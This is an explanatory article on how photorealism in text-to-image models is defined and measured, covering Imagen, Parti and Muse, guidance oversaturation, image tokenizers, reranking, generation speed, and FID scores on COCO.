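# Photorealism in Text-to-Image Models: How It Is Measured, How Systems Compare, and What It Means for Detecting Synthetic Images

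## What photorealism means

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Photorealism is how closely that picture resembles a photograph. Computer graphics researchers pursued photorealism for decades before text-to-image models existed, often by simulating how light travels through a scene. Text-to-image models instead learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images.

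Three Google systems, all old by the standards of late 2026, generate images in different ways. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, May 2022) introduced Imagen, a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise from it in many steps. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, June 2022) described Parti, an autoregressive model, which makes an image as a sequence of tokens (codes that each stand for a small patch of the picture) and predicts each token from those before it. *Muse* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2023) introduced the system of the same name, a masked token model, which starts with all image tokens hidden and fills in many of them at each step.

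### Resemblance and indistinguishability

Photorealism can mean looking like a photograph or, more strictly, being indistinguishable from one. Photorealist painters imitate the marks a camera leaves, such as a limited range between dark and bright, a shallow depth of field and strict linear perspective. *Photo-Realism*, an undated note on the term, likens the results to caricatures of photographs, since the painters exaggerate these effects and viewers rarely mistake the canvas for the real thing. Computer graphics researchers usually use the stricter sense. Ferwerda (2003), in *Three Varieties of Realism in Computer Graphics*, proposed separate criteria for different kinds of realism. Ogawa and Narumi (2026), in *The Effect of Photorealism Consistency between the Virtual Hands and Environment*, list the three as photorealism, physical realism and functional realism, and define the first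 as being indistinguishable from a photograph. Writers on generated images have not agreed on one sense. *Crafting Synthetic Realities* (2024) treats photorealism as a visual style that simulates reality, which could also describe a painting.

Treating photorealism as a matter of degree covers both senses, since images can resemble photographs more or less closely and, at the upper end, be indistinguishable from them. The scale has to measure appearance rather than origin because, as *Photo-Realism* jokingly notes, photographing any computer-generated picture literally produces a photograph. An image is photorealistic to the extent that it looks like a camera's record of the scene it shows, so photographing a cartoon poster doesn't make the cartoon any more photorealistic. Photorealism doesn't require a particular finish, or even sharpness, because studio portraits, security camera stills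 and blurry phone pictures all come from cameras and look nothing alike.

### What photorealism leaves out

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 models on twelve aspects, including three that people often confuse. It defines "quality" as whether images look like real photographs, "alignment" as whether they match the text, and "aesthetics" as whether they are pleasing. No model led on all twelve aspects, but OpenAI's DALL-E 2 stood out for alignment and Openjourney for aesthetics.

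Image-text alignment, how well an image matches its prompt, is the easiest of these to confuse with photorealism, because a user who asks for a photograph of something wants both. But an image can match its prompt well without looking real. Saharia and colleagues tested Imagen on captions of everyday photographs. Raters scored its images 91.4 out of 100 for alignment, against 91.9 for the original photographs, but when asked which image looked more real, they chose Imagen's in only about 39% of comparisons. Yu and colleagues report that when raters found an older system's image more realistic than Parti's, it was usually because Parti had produced a cartoon or illustration, though one that generally matched the prompt well.

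Making an image more appealing can make it less photorealistic. *Position* (2025), a paper on automatic image scoring, collected photographs with deliberate flaws such as motion blur or grain, used an image model to generate clean versions of the same content, and scored both with HPSv3, a program that predicts which images people will prefer. The prompt for both called for the flaws, but HPSv3 still strongly favored the clean generated picture over the real photograph. Tuning a model to raise such a score will probably make its images less like much of what cameras produce. Human judges have biases too. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) links facial attractiveness to people's preferences among generated images and suggests that it may shift leaderboard rankings, though no single experiment in the paper rules out every other explanation.

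Physical plausibility is more closely related to photorealism. In one Parti picture of horses pulling a carriage on the Moon, the lighting was inconsistent across the Statue of Liberty, the Moon and the Earth. A viewer who notices such an inconsistency will stop believing that a camera took the picture, but many viewers do not notice. Real photographs can also look wrong. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of warping from a fish-eye lens.

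Diversity is a property of a set of images, not of a single image. For comparison with Parti, Yu and colleagues built a retrieval system that returned the best-matching existing image for each prompt instead of generating one. In one test, the system returned only 17,782 different photographs for 30,000 captions. Each was as photorealistic as an image can be, but the set was repetitive. Generative models have a similar trade-off, since guidance, a sampling method that pushes the output towards the prompt, usually reduces diversity. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones, depends on both realism and diversity.

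Finally, truth is whether the scene happened. Given a prompt for a blue Porsche 356, a smaller version of Parti produced a clean-looking car that never existed and seemed to combine several two-seaters of the 1960s. Most people would miss the error because the picture looks right, but someone who knows old sports cars would catch it.

### Four hard cases

One of Parti's test prompts describes an astronaut riding a horse through a forest. If the light and lens blur in the generated picture were faultless, it would look as if a camera had taken it, and in that sense it would be highly photorealistic, even though the ride never took place. The scene could be staged, but many viewers would guess from the subject alone that the picture was synthetic. Kamali and colleagues define photorealism by how badly people do at telling generated images from real ones, and their catalogue of giveaways includes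 scenes that are possible but unlikely, such as a selfie with a bear. By their definition, the unlikely subject makes the astronaut picture less photorealistic.

Their approach has the advantage of replacing a rater's opinion with a right or wrong answer. But the error rate depends on the subject as well as the rendering, unless the experimenters match the subjects of the real and generated pictures. Kamali and colleagues partly did this by basing the scenarios for their generated images on real photographs. Defining photorealism by appearance seems better, because otherwise the same rendering would be more or less photorealistic depending on how ordinary its subject was.

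A heavily retouched portrait presents the opposite problem, because a camera took it but it may not look like a photograph. The nearest evidence comes from much simpler pictures. Rademacher (2002), in *Measuring the Perceived Visual Realism of Images*, showed 18 people photographs of plain objects such as cubes and told them only that each image might be a photograph or computer-generated. Participants called objects with smooth, spray-painted surfaces "real" 39% of the time and objects with rough, brush-painted surfaces 71% of the time. The study did not test faces, but Kamali and colleagues list waxy and glossy skin among the signs of generated people, so retouching that removes every pore probably makes a portrait less photorealistic, even though it is still a photograph.

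Viewers can also call a blurred snapshot fake, even though, unlike the retouched portrait, it keeps the marks a camera leaves. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, participants judged real photographs correctly 74% of the time on average, but only 28% of the time for the worst-judged photograph. Blur need not be the cause of such errors. They are partly due to suspicion, as participants initially called 63% of images fake, a bias that faded after a few pictures. Photorealism therefore depends on who is looking and what they expect, so a rating from 2022 may not carry over to viewers in 2026, who have seen far more generated images.

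The last case is a convincing photograph of the wrong subject. Given the well-known test prompt "A horse riding an astronaut", Yu and colleagues found it very hard to stop Parti from producing the more usual astronaut riding a horse. A flawless picture of that scene would be fully photorealistic but would fail on alignment. Real photographs can fail in the same way. On captions of everyday scenes, raters judged the retrieval system's pictures more realistic than Parti's for 54.8% of prompts, but a better match for only 44.8%. On a more fanciful set of prompts, raters preferred Parti for realism too, at 63.2%. This is odd if the retrieved pictures were photographs. Some may have been drawings, since many of the prompts ask for art. Raters may also have judged photographs less realistic because they showed the wrong thing, in which case the realism scores partly measure alignment.

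### Three claims in one word

Calling a model photorealistic can mean that raters find its images realistic, that people cannot tell its images from photographs, or, most ambitiously, that no test by a person or a program can tell them apart. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as if it supported the next.

High ratings do not imply that people are fooled. Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not strike them as synthetic at first glance. Their participants still identified generated images correctly in 76% of observations, where guessing would give 50%. Ratings that compare one model with another are weaker evidence still, because a model can beat all its rivals even if none of its images would pass for a photograph. Comparisons with real photographs are more informative but still need care. *RealGen* (2025) reports that its model won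 nearly 50% of its pairings with real images, while 8 of 13 competing models won fewer than 30%, and suggests that its outputs can therefore be confused with reality. That may be right, but an average of 50% would also result if half of the images clearly beat the photographs and the other half clearly lost.

An image that fools people does not necessarily fool detectors, the programs that classify an image as generated or photographic from its content. The standard example is the faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier family of image generators. Kamali and colleagues cite studies in which people could not distinguish such faces from real portraits, and others in which detectors identified GAN images by traces in their frequency spectrum, meaning statistical patterns in the fine detail. Blurring or resizing an image weakens those traces, so a detector may recognize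 the original file but miss an altered copy. A claim that no test can detect an image therefore needs to be qualified by the tests used and any processing applied to the image. Nobody can establish the unqualified claim, because it covers tests that have not been invented yet. Experimenters can only show that particular detectors fail on particular images.

A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones either. If a model reproduced a photograph of one of Rademacher's spray-painted scenes pixel for pixel, no person or program could tell the copy from the original by its content, but most viewers would probably still call it "not real".

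### Three sets of prompts

The meaning of a realism score also depends on the prompts used. The oldest of the three common sets comes from COCO, an image collection that Lin, Maire and colleagues described in *Microsoft COCO* (2014) and built to train programs to recognize objects. It holds 328,000 images of everyday scenes, with 91 types of object that a four-year-old could name. The researchers took images from Flickr, a site where amateur photographers post their pictures, and searched for pairs such as "dog + car" because a search for "dog" alone tends to bring up large, centered dogs. People then wrote five captions for each image, which later became prompts. The captions average about ten words; one reads "A bowl of broccoli and apples with a utensil." Imagen, Parti and Muse were all tested on COCO. An image is realistic by this standard if it resembles amateur pictures of ordinary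 life, a narrower category than photographs in general.

Saharia and colleagues built DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, because they thought COCO's prompts were too limited to show the differences between models. The categories include colors, counting, spatial positions, rare words, misspellings and conflicting combinations, such as a panda making latte art or a horse riding an astronaut. Yu and colleagues built a larger set, PartiPrompts, with about 1,600 prompts, each labeled with one of 12 subject categories, such as animals or vehicles, and one of 11 kinds of difficulty, such as quantity, perspective or imagination. They took about 7% of the prompts from earlier papers and wrote the rest.

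Each COCO prompt describes an existing photograph, so every prompt has a real counterpart. The prompts in the newer sets, DrawBench and PartiPrompts, were written without a photograph and often describe scenes no camera could have recorded, such as "a peaceful lakeside landscape with migrating herd of sauropods" in PartiPrompts. Raters therefore have no real image to compare with the generated one, and FID has no matching set of real images to use as a reference. Saharia and colleagues instead had raters compare DrawBench images from different models, which can show that one model is more realistic than another but not how far either falls short of a photograph. Retrieving existing images does not solve the problem, because Yu and colleagues found that retrieval produced no matching picture for many of their prompts. Raters could still compare the light, water and skin in the sauropod image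 with photographs of lakes and elephants, which is a reasonable check on the rendering but looser than a comparison with a photograph of the same scene.

Some of the prompts do not call for a photograph. DrawBench, for example, includes "A medieval painting of the wifi not working". An average realism score over such a set combines prompts where photorealism is the goal with prompts where it would be a mistake.

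## How Imagen, Parti and Muse make an image

Imagen, Parti and Muse all convert the prompt into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text or images in a neural network), generate a small or compressed picture from them, and expand it to full size. Realism can suffer at any of these stages. In Imagen, the main risks are overly strong guidance and enlarging a tiny picture. Parti and Muse lose fine detail in their image tokenizers, the networks that turn images into codes and back.

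### Imagen: turning noise into a picture

Imagen uses T5-XXL, a language model that Google had trained on text alone, to turn the prompt into a sequence of embeddings. The encoder's 4.6 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) stayed fixed while the image networks trained. Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging the encoder improved both alignment and image quality more than enlarging the image network did. On DrawBench, raters also preferred Imagen with T5-XXL to Imagen with CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on captioned images, although the two versions had scored about the same on COCO. Here too, the quality ratings may partly measure alignment.

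The first image network, with 2 billion parameters, produces a picture of only 64×64 pixels. To train it, the researchers took an image $x$, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and mixed it with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$. The number $t$ runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (almost pure noise), and as it rises $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows. The network $\hat{x}_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the text embeddings $c$, and guesses the clean image. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

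$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\, c) - x \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

This is the average squared difference between the guess and the true image, with a weight $w_t$ that makes some noise levels count more than others.

To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly asks the network for its guess. It does not jump straight to that guess. One of the two samplers in Imagen moves from noise level $t$ to a slightly lower level $s$ by the rule

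$$z_s = \alpha_s \hat{x} + \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}\,(z_t - \alpha_t \hat{x})$$

The term in brackets is the noise that remains if the guess is right, and the rule keeps only part of it. The steps must be small because the early guesses are poor. When $z_t$ is nearly all noise, many images are consistent with it, and the guess with the lowest squared error is their average, which is blurry. Sharper detail appears only as the noise falls.

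### Why strong guidance looks unnatural

With this procedure alone, images tend to follow the prompt loosely. Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence. During training, the researchers removed the text from 10% of the examples, so that the same network learned to denoise both with and without a prompt. At each sampling step the network then makes two predictions of the noise, and the sampler combines them:

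$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c) = w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) + (1 - w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Here $w$ is the guidance weight, unrelated to $w_t$ above. The right-hand side equals $\epsilon_\theta(z_t) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$, so the formula multiplies the difference the prompt makes by $w$. A weight of 1 leaves the ordinary prediction unchanged.

The same arithmetic applies to the predicted pixel values and can push them out of range. Suppose the network predicts 0.3 for a pixel without the prompt and 0.6 with it. At a weight of 5, the combined prediction is 0.3 + 5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 1.8, although no training image has a value above 1. The sampler then feeds this result back into the network, which has never trained on such inputs. The errors grow from step to step, and in the worst cases the process diverges. Saharia and colleagues blame this mismatch between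 training and sampling inputs for the highly saturated, unnatural images that strong guidance produces.

Static thresholding clips every pixel value to the range from −1 to 1 at each step. This prevents blank images, but a pixel at 1.8 and a neighbor at 1.2 both become 1.0, so bright areas merge into flat patches. The colors are also still too strong.

Their alternative, dynamic thresholding, first finds a limit $s$ such that nearly all the predicted values lie between $-s$ and $s$. In their published examples, the limit covers 99.5% of the values, so about 61 of the 12,288 values in a 64×64 color picture fall outside it. If $s$ is greater than 1, the sampler clips the outliers to $\pm s$ and divides the whole picture by $s$. With $s$ = 1.5, the pixel at 1.8 is clipped to 1.5 and then divided to give 1.0. Its neighbor at 1.2 becomes 0.8, so the two pixels still differ. A pixel at 0.6 becomes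 0.4 even though it was already within range, because the division pulls the entire picture towards middle gray. In the researchers' tests, dynamic thresholding gave better alignment than static thresholding over a wide range of weights, with similar or better FID, and produced visibly more natural pictures at high weights.

Later researchers have looked for the cause in the guidance formula itself. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, split the change that guidance makes into two parts. One is parallel to the predicted image $D$, meaning that it is a multiple of the image itself, and the other is at right angles to it. When the parallel part $\Delta D^{\parallel}$ points the same way as the image, adding it gives

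$$D + (w-1)\,\Delta D^{\parallel} = \left[1 + (w-1)\,\frac{\lVert \Delta D^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert D \rVert}\right] D$$

Adding the parallel part raises the image's contrast. If that part is a tenth as large as the image and the weight is 5, every value grows by 40%. In their comparison, guidance with only the parallel part increased saturation but hardly improved the picture otherwise, while guidance with only the other part improved quality without oversaturating the colors. Their full method, which shrinks the parallel part and limits the size of each change, lowered the average saturation of Stable Diffusion XL images from 0.28 to 0.18 at a weight of 15.

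Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, instead attribute oversaturation to redundant information that accumulates step by step in the low frequencies (the broad areas of color and brightness). The explanations may well be compatible. Most of an ordinary image's strength is in its low frequencies, so multiplying the image by a number above 1 at every step would add most to them and also push pixels out of range.

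Sadat and colleagues point out that dynamic thresholding relies on pixel values with a known range, so it does not carry over directly to latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed version of the image. They also find that it tends to produce images lacking in detail. Saharia and colleagues had claimed that it gave more detail, but they were comparing it with static thresholding, a weak baseline. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction to the field, still lists dynamic thresholding among the fixes for oversaturation, alongside rescaling the guidance term.

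Guidance is still used, and the best weight depends on the model and the data. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, Razavi, Leng and Zheng (2026) trained two small text-to-image models with their method. In one model, raising the guidance weight from 1 to 2 improved FID from 8.26 to 4.55. In the other, raising it from 1 to 8 worsened FID from 3.90 to 5.04.

### Enlarging the picture

Imagen's first network produces a 64×64-pixel image, which two more diffusion models enlarge. One, with 600 million parameters, enlarges it to 256×256, and the other, with 400 million, takes it to 1024×1024, which is 256 times the original number of pixels. Both start from noise, like the first network, but receive the smaller image as well as the text embeddings. Pores, fur and the weave of a fabric are too fine to show in 64×64 pixels, so the two enlarging models have to add these textures.

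Saharia and colleagues generated small pictures from prompts beginning "A photo of", then gave the two enlarging models a different prompt, such as one beginning "An oil painting of". The result kept roughly the same composition but looked like a painting. Enlarging can therefore change a picture's style, so a good small picture does not guarantee a photorealistic large one.

The enlarging models train on shrunken copies of real images, but during generation they receive the previous model's output, mistakes included. The researchers therefore added a random amount of noise to the small pictures during training and gave the network the noise level as an input. This made the enlarging models rely less on the individual pixels of the input and more on the text. Training without the added noise gave worse results. For their best pictures, the researchers usually added a little noise during generation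 too, at a level of 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, although adding none gave the best FID.

Imagen was weaker at depicting people. Its share of wins against real photographs rose from 39% to about 44% when the researchers left out captions that mention people. The small size of the first picture may be part of the reason. A face that takes up an eighth of the picture's width is only 8 pixels wide at that stage, so the enlarging models have to add the eyes and mouth almost from scratch, and viewers quickly notice mistakes in faces.

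### Parti: one token after another

Parti treats image generation like translation, with text as the input language and image tokens as the output language. The encoder of its tokenizer, ViT-VQGAN, turns a 256×256 image into a 32×32 grid of embeddings. The tokenizer then replaces each embedding with the nearest of the 8,192 in its codebook, so the image becomes a sequence of 1,024 tokens, each standing for a patch of roughly 8×8 pixels. A decoder turns the tokens back into pixels.

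This compresses the image to less than 1% of its original size. The original has 196,608 color values, normally stored as one byte each. Each of the 1,024 tokens is one of 8,192 codes, which takes 13 bits to store, so together they take up 1,664 bytes. The decoder has to fill in everything the codes leave out, and it does so in the same way whether the tokens come from a real photograph or from Parti. If it cannot restore the small lettering on a photographed shop sign, it is unlikely to produce convincing small lettering in a generated street scene.

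Yu and colleagues put considerable work into the decoder for this reason. They first trained a small tokenizer of about 30 million parameters, then froze its encoder and codebook and trained a much larger decoder, of about 600 million parameters, to get sharper pictures from the same codes. Zooming in on some images revealed a pattern of pixelation, with isolated pixels stuck at extreme values. They traced this to a numerical weakness in the decoder's last layer, just before a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They fixed it by removing the sigmoid and the training loss that went with it, so that the decoder output color values directly. Because the codes stayed the same, they could apply the fix to a finished tokenizer by retraining only the decoder.

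The second stage is a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. One part, the text encoder, processes the prompt, and the other predicts the image tokens one at a time, row by row. For each token, the network assigns a probability to each of the 8,192 codes, and the sampler draws one. Unlike Imagen, Parti trains its text encoder together with the rest of the system. A separate module with only about 30 million parameters enlarges the result from 256×256 to 1024×1024 without using the prompt, so this step takes far less computation than it does in Imagen.

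The researchers trained transformers of four sizes, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, all with the same tokenizer. On PartiPrompts, raters preferred the largest model to the 3-billion-parameter model on 62.7% of prompts for how well the image matched the prompt, but on 56.8% for realism. On the simplest prompts, the larger model had no advantage in realism. The researchers think realism depends largely on the tokenizer, so a bigger transformer mainly helps the image match the prompt. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by changing the tokenizer while keeping the transformer the same.

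### How much detail a tokenizer loses

*TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss directly by encoding real images with various tokenizers, decoding them, and checking whether a text recognition program could still read the words. At 256×256, the program could read 93% of the words when the images had only been shrunk, but 1.1% after they had passed through VQGAN, the older design on which the tokenizers of Parti and Muse build. The paper also compared faces using a face recognition program, on a scale where 1 means the program finds no difference. Shrinking alone scored 0.93 and VQGAN scored 0.10.

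Tokenizers preserve more text when the patches are smaller. LlamaGen's tokenizer preserved 4.3% of the words with one token for every 16×16 pixels, but 29.4% with one for every 8×8. Parti uses the smaller patches, so VQGAN's result probably understates how well Parti's tokenizer preserves text. Wu and colleagues did not test Parti's or Muse's tokenizer. They did test latent diffusion models, which compress images without rounding to a fixed list of codes. The best of these, FLUX.1-dev, kept 75.9% of the words, but Stable Diffusion XL kept only 34.2%, less than the 44.6% kept by UniTok, a tokenizer that combines several lists of codes. A fixed list therefore makes text harder to preserve, but good design can partly make up for this. Imagen avoids the problem by working on pixels throughout.

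Some of the loss comes from how tokenizers are trained. Training usually averages the error over the whole image, so errors in a face or a line of text often have little effect because they cover only a small area. Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *InsightTok*, added penalties for errors in faces and text. At 512×512, their tokenizer preserved 53% of the words in the same benchmark, against 15% for LlamaGen's tokenizer with the same number of tokens and codes. Face similarity rose less, from 0.25 to 0.36. They then trained two image generators in the same way, one on each tokenizer, and the generator with the new tokenizer produced clearer text and more faithful faces. This experiment, which the Parti paper lacks, supports the claim that the tokenizer limits realism, at least for text and faces.

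A better tokenizer does not always give better images. Chang and colleagues used a VQGAN in Muse instead of the newer ViT-VQGAN that Parti uses, because Muse performed better with the VQGAN. Codes that reconstruct an image more accurately may also be harder to predict from a prompt, which would offset some of the benefit of the more accurate reconstruction.

### Picking the best of sixteen

For the results in the Parti paper, Yu and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt and used a second model, CoCa, to pick the ones that best matched the text. OpenAI's first DALL-E had used 512 images per prompt. Parti also uses guidance, which it applies to token probabilities.

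CoCa scores alignment, so reranking will not necessarily select the most photorealistic image. Reranking probably helps realism indirectly, since the researchers note that images with impossible scenes, such as a robot straddling a racing car in a nonsensical way, usually ranked low. But the ranking is unreliable even on alignment. For the prompt "ten red apples", the eight top-ranked images in one batch contained 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 apples.

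Reranking also complicates comparisons between systems. Saharia and colleagues evaluated random samples from Imagen. The Parti results show the best of 16 images, as ranked by CoCa, and Chang and colleagues used CLIP to select the best of 16 Muse images for their comparison with Stable Diffusion. A user who generates a single image with Parti or Muse should expect a worse image, on average, than the published examples.

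### Muse: many tokens at once

Like Imagen, Muse uses the frozen T5-XXL encoder, and like Parti, it generates tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Its first network produces a coarser grid than Parti's, with 16×16 = 256 tokens for a 256×256 image, so each token covers four times the area. A second network translates these into 64×64 = 4,096 tokens for a 512×512 image. Chang and colleagues used two steps because a network that predicted the large grid directly favored small details over the overall scene.

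During training, the researchers hid a random share of the tokens in each image and had the network predict them from the rest and from the prompt. They drew the hidden share $r$ from the distribution

$$p(r) = \frac{2}{\pi}\,(1 - r^2)^{-1/2}, \qquad 0 \le r < 1$$

which has a mean of $2/\pi$, or about 64%, and favors high values. This makes the task harder, but it also resembles the task during generation, which begins with everything hidden.

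To generate an image, the network predicts all the hidden tokens at once. The sampler keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, hides the others again and repeats. This takes 24 steps for the 256 tokens of the small grid but only 8 for the 4,096 tokens of the large one, because the small grid already determines what the picture shows.

Muse also uses guidance, but applies it to the scores that the network converts into a probability for each code. If $\ell_c$ is the score with the prompt and $\ell_u$ the score without it, the sampler uses $(1+t)\,\ell_c - t\,\ell_u$. Here $t$ is the guidance strength, not a noise level, and it rises steadily during sampling. Early tokens can therefore vary freely, which preserves some diversity, while later ones follow the prompt more closely. Strong guidance cannot push pixels out of range as it does in Imagen, because the output is always a code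 from the list, but it can still make the choice of codes too narrow and the images too similar.

The tokenizer limits detail here too. Much like Yu and colleagues, Chang and colleagues responded by training a larger decoder for the existing codes. In their one published example, a photograph of a shop front, the new decoder better preserved the house number, the sign and the bars on the windows, though the difference is visible only at 200% zoom or more.

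### Three ways to divide up a probability

The parts of an image depend on one another, and there are too many possible images to assign a probability to each directly. Imagen, Parti and Muse therefore each break the probability of a whole image into smaller pieces that a network can learn.

Parti uses the chain rule of probability. For tokens $x_1$ to $x_{1024}$ and a prompt $c$,

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{1024} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$$

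This is exact, since any probability distribution over the tokens can be written in this form. The drawback is that Parti generates tokens in a fixed order, from the top of the picture to the bottom, and cannot go back to correct one that later turns out not to fit.

Muse groups the tokens into sets $S_1$ to $S_{24}$, one for each step of its first network, and treats the tokens within a set as independent of one another:

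$$p(x \mid c) \approx \prod_{k=1}^{24} \prod_{i \in S_k} p(x_i \mid x_{S_1}, \dots, x_{S_{k-1}}, c)$$

This is only an approximation. Suppose two hidden tokens represent the lenses of a pair of sunglasses, which are equally likely to be blue or red. If the sampler fills in both at the same step, the lenses will differ in color half the time. Parti would draw one lens first and match the other to it. Filling in the most confident predictions first reduces this risk, since a token with two equally likely values will usually be filled in later, when its surroundings are clearer. But Muse, like Parti, never revises a token once it is in place.

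Imagen divides the process by noise level instead of by location. Each of its three networks goes through a sequence of noisy images from $z_{t_1}$ (pure noise) to $z_{t_T}$ (the finished picture), with the probability

$$p(z_{t_1}) \prod_{k=1}^{T-1} p(z_{t_{k+1}} \mid z_{t_k}, c)$$

where $c$ also includes the smaller picture in the two enlarging networks. Every step changes every pixel, so later steps can still correct an arm or a shadow that went wrong earlier, as long as enough noise remains. This should favor consistent lighting and shapes across the picture, though none of the three papers isolates that effect. The price is that the network has to process the whole image at each of many steps.

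### Speed

In January 2023, Chang and colleagues compared generation times per batch on the same type of Google chip, a TPUv4. The versions of Parti and Muse they compared each have 3 billion parameters.

| System | What one step produces | Steps for a 256×256 image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | A less noisy version of every pixel | Hundreds | 9.1 s |
| Parti-3B | One token | 1,024 | 6.4 s |
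| Muse-3B | About 11 tokens on average | 24 | 0.5 s |

Muse was about 18 times as fast as Imagen and 13 times as fast as Parti, mostly because it needed far fewer steps. For larger images, Muse took 1.3 seconds at 512×512 and Imagen took 13.3 seconds at 1024×1024. The table does not include the 20-billion-parameter version of Parti, which produced that system's best images and was presumably slower than the version listed.

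Speed can improve realism indirectly, because a faster system can generate more candidates for reranking in the same time. Diffusion models could narrow the speed gap of 2023 by using fewer steps. Chang and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had already found ways to do this, though few had tried them on large text-to-image models. Sadat and colleagues tested their guidance method on SDXL-Lightning, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only a few steps, and Razavi and colleagues used 50 steps for their text-to-image models in 2026.

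## What the three systems scored on FID

The three systems scored almost the same on FID, where lower is better. The largest Parti model scored 7.23, Imagen 7.27 and Muse 7.88. The scores are too close, and the tests too different, to show which way of generating images is most realistic.

### How FID is computed

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to evaluate GANs. The Inception Score, the usual measure at the time, did not compare generated images with real ones.

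FID compares the two sets through Inception-v3, a network that learned to recognize objects in photographs. The calculation ignores the network's final answer ("dog", "bus") and uses the output of its last pooling layer, an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Each image becomes a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and each set of images becomes a cloud of points. The next step fits a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to each cloud. FID is the squared Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians:

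$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the generated images' embeddings, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those of the real images. The mean lists the average of each of the 2,048 numbers in an embedding. The covariance is a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Its diagonal contains the variance of each number, and its other entries measure how each pair of numbers varies together. The first term adds up the squared differences between the two means. The trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and $(C\,C_w)^{1/2}$ is the matrix that gives $C\,C_w$ when multiplied by itself.

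If the embedding had only one number, the formula would reduce to $(m - m_w)^2 + (s - s_w)^2$, where $s$ and $s_w$ are the standard deviations. For means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, this gives

$$(0-1)^2 + (1-2)^2 = 1 + 1 = 2$$

Half of this distance comes from the difference in spread. A lack of variety in the generated images raises FID even when the means are equal. For example, if the generated images had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the real ones had a standard deviation of 1, the distance would be 0.25.

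The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix also affect FID. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both real and generated images. If their correlation is 0.8 in real images but −0.8 in generated ones, the distance is 1.6. FID ignores any difference that does not affect the mean or covariance. For example, the distance between a fair coin toss that gives −1 or 1 and a standard bell curve is zero because they have the same mean and variance, even though the coin toss has only two possible values and the bell curve covers a continuous range.

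Heusel and colleagues tested FID on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to the pictures, or replaced up to 75% of them with images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of many kinds of objects. FID rose steadily with each disturbance, while the Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way. FID measures the distance from one particular set of images, so adding real photographs of other things to a set of faces raises it.

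FID also depends on the number of images. Two random samples from the same collection have slightly different means and covariances, so the FID between them is above zero, and it tends to be higher for smaller samples. Researchers therefore usually use 30,000 generated images on COCO and call the result FID-30K. *Make-A-Scene* (Gafni, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) reports an FID of 2.47 between COCO's own training and validation photographs, as an estimate of how low a score could realistically go.

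### The scores on COCO

In the standard test, researchers generate images from 30,000 captions in COCO's validation set and compare them with real validation photographs at 256×256 pixels. The scores below are zero-shot, meaning the models were not trained on COCO. DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, two diffusion models from OpenAI, are included for context.

| System | Type | Zero-shot FID-30K |
|---|---|---|
| Parti, 20 billion parameters | Autoregressive | 7.23 |
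| Imagen | Diffusion | 7.27 |
| Muse, 3 billion | Masked token | 7.88 |
| Parti, 3 billion | Autoregressive | 8.10 |
| DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | 10.39 |
| Parti, 750 million | Autoregressive | 10.71 |
| GLIDE | Diffusion | 12.24 |
| Parti, 350 million | Autoregressive | 14.10 |

The four Parti models are the fairest comparison in the table, because they share their training data, tokenizer and reranking model. FID fell by about 3.1 points per doubling in size between the two smallest models, 1.3 points per doubling from 750 million to 3 billion parameters, and only 0.3 per doubling from 3 billion to 20 billion. The gap between the smallest and largest Parti models is 6.87 points, about ten times the gap between the best Parti model and Muse. On this test, size within one method mattered far more than the choice between the three methods.

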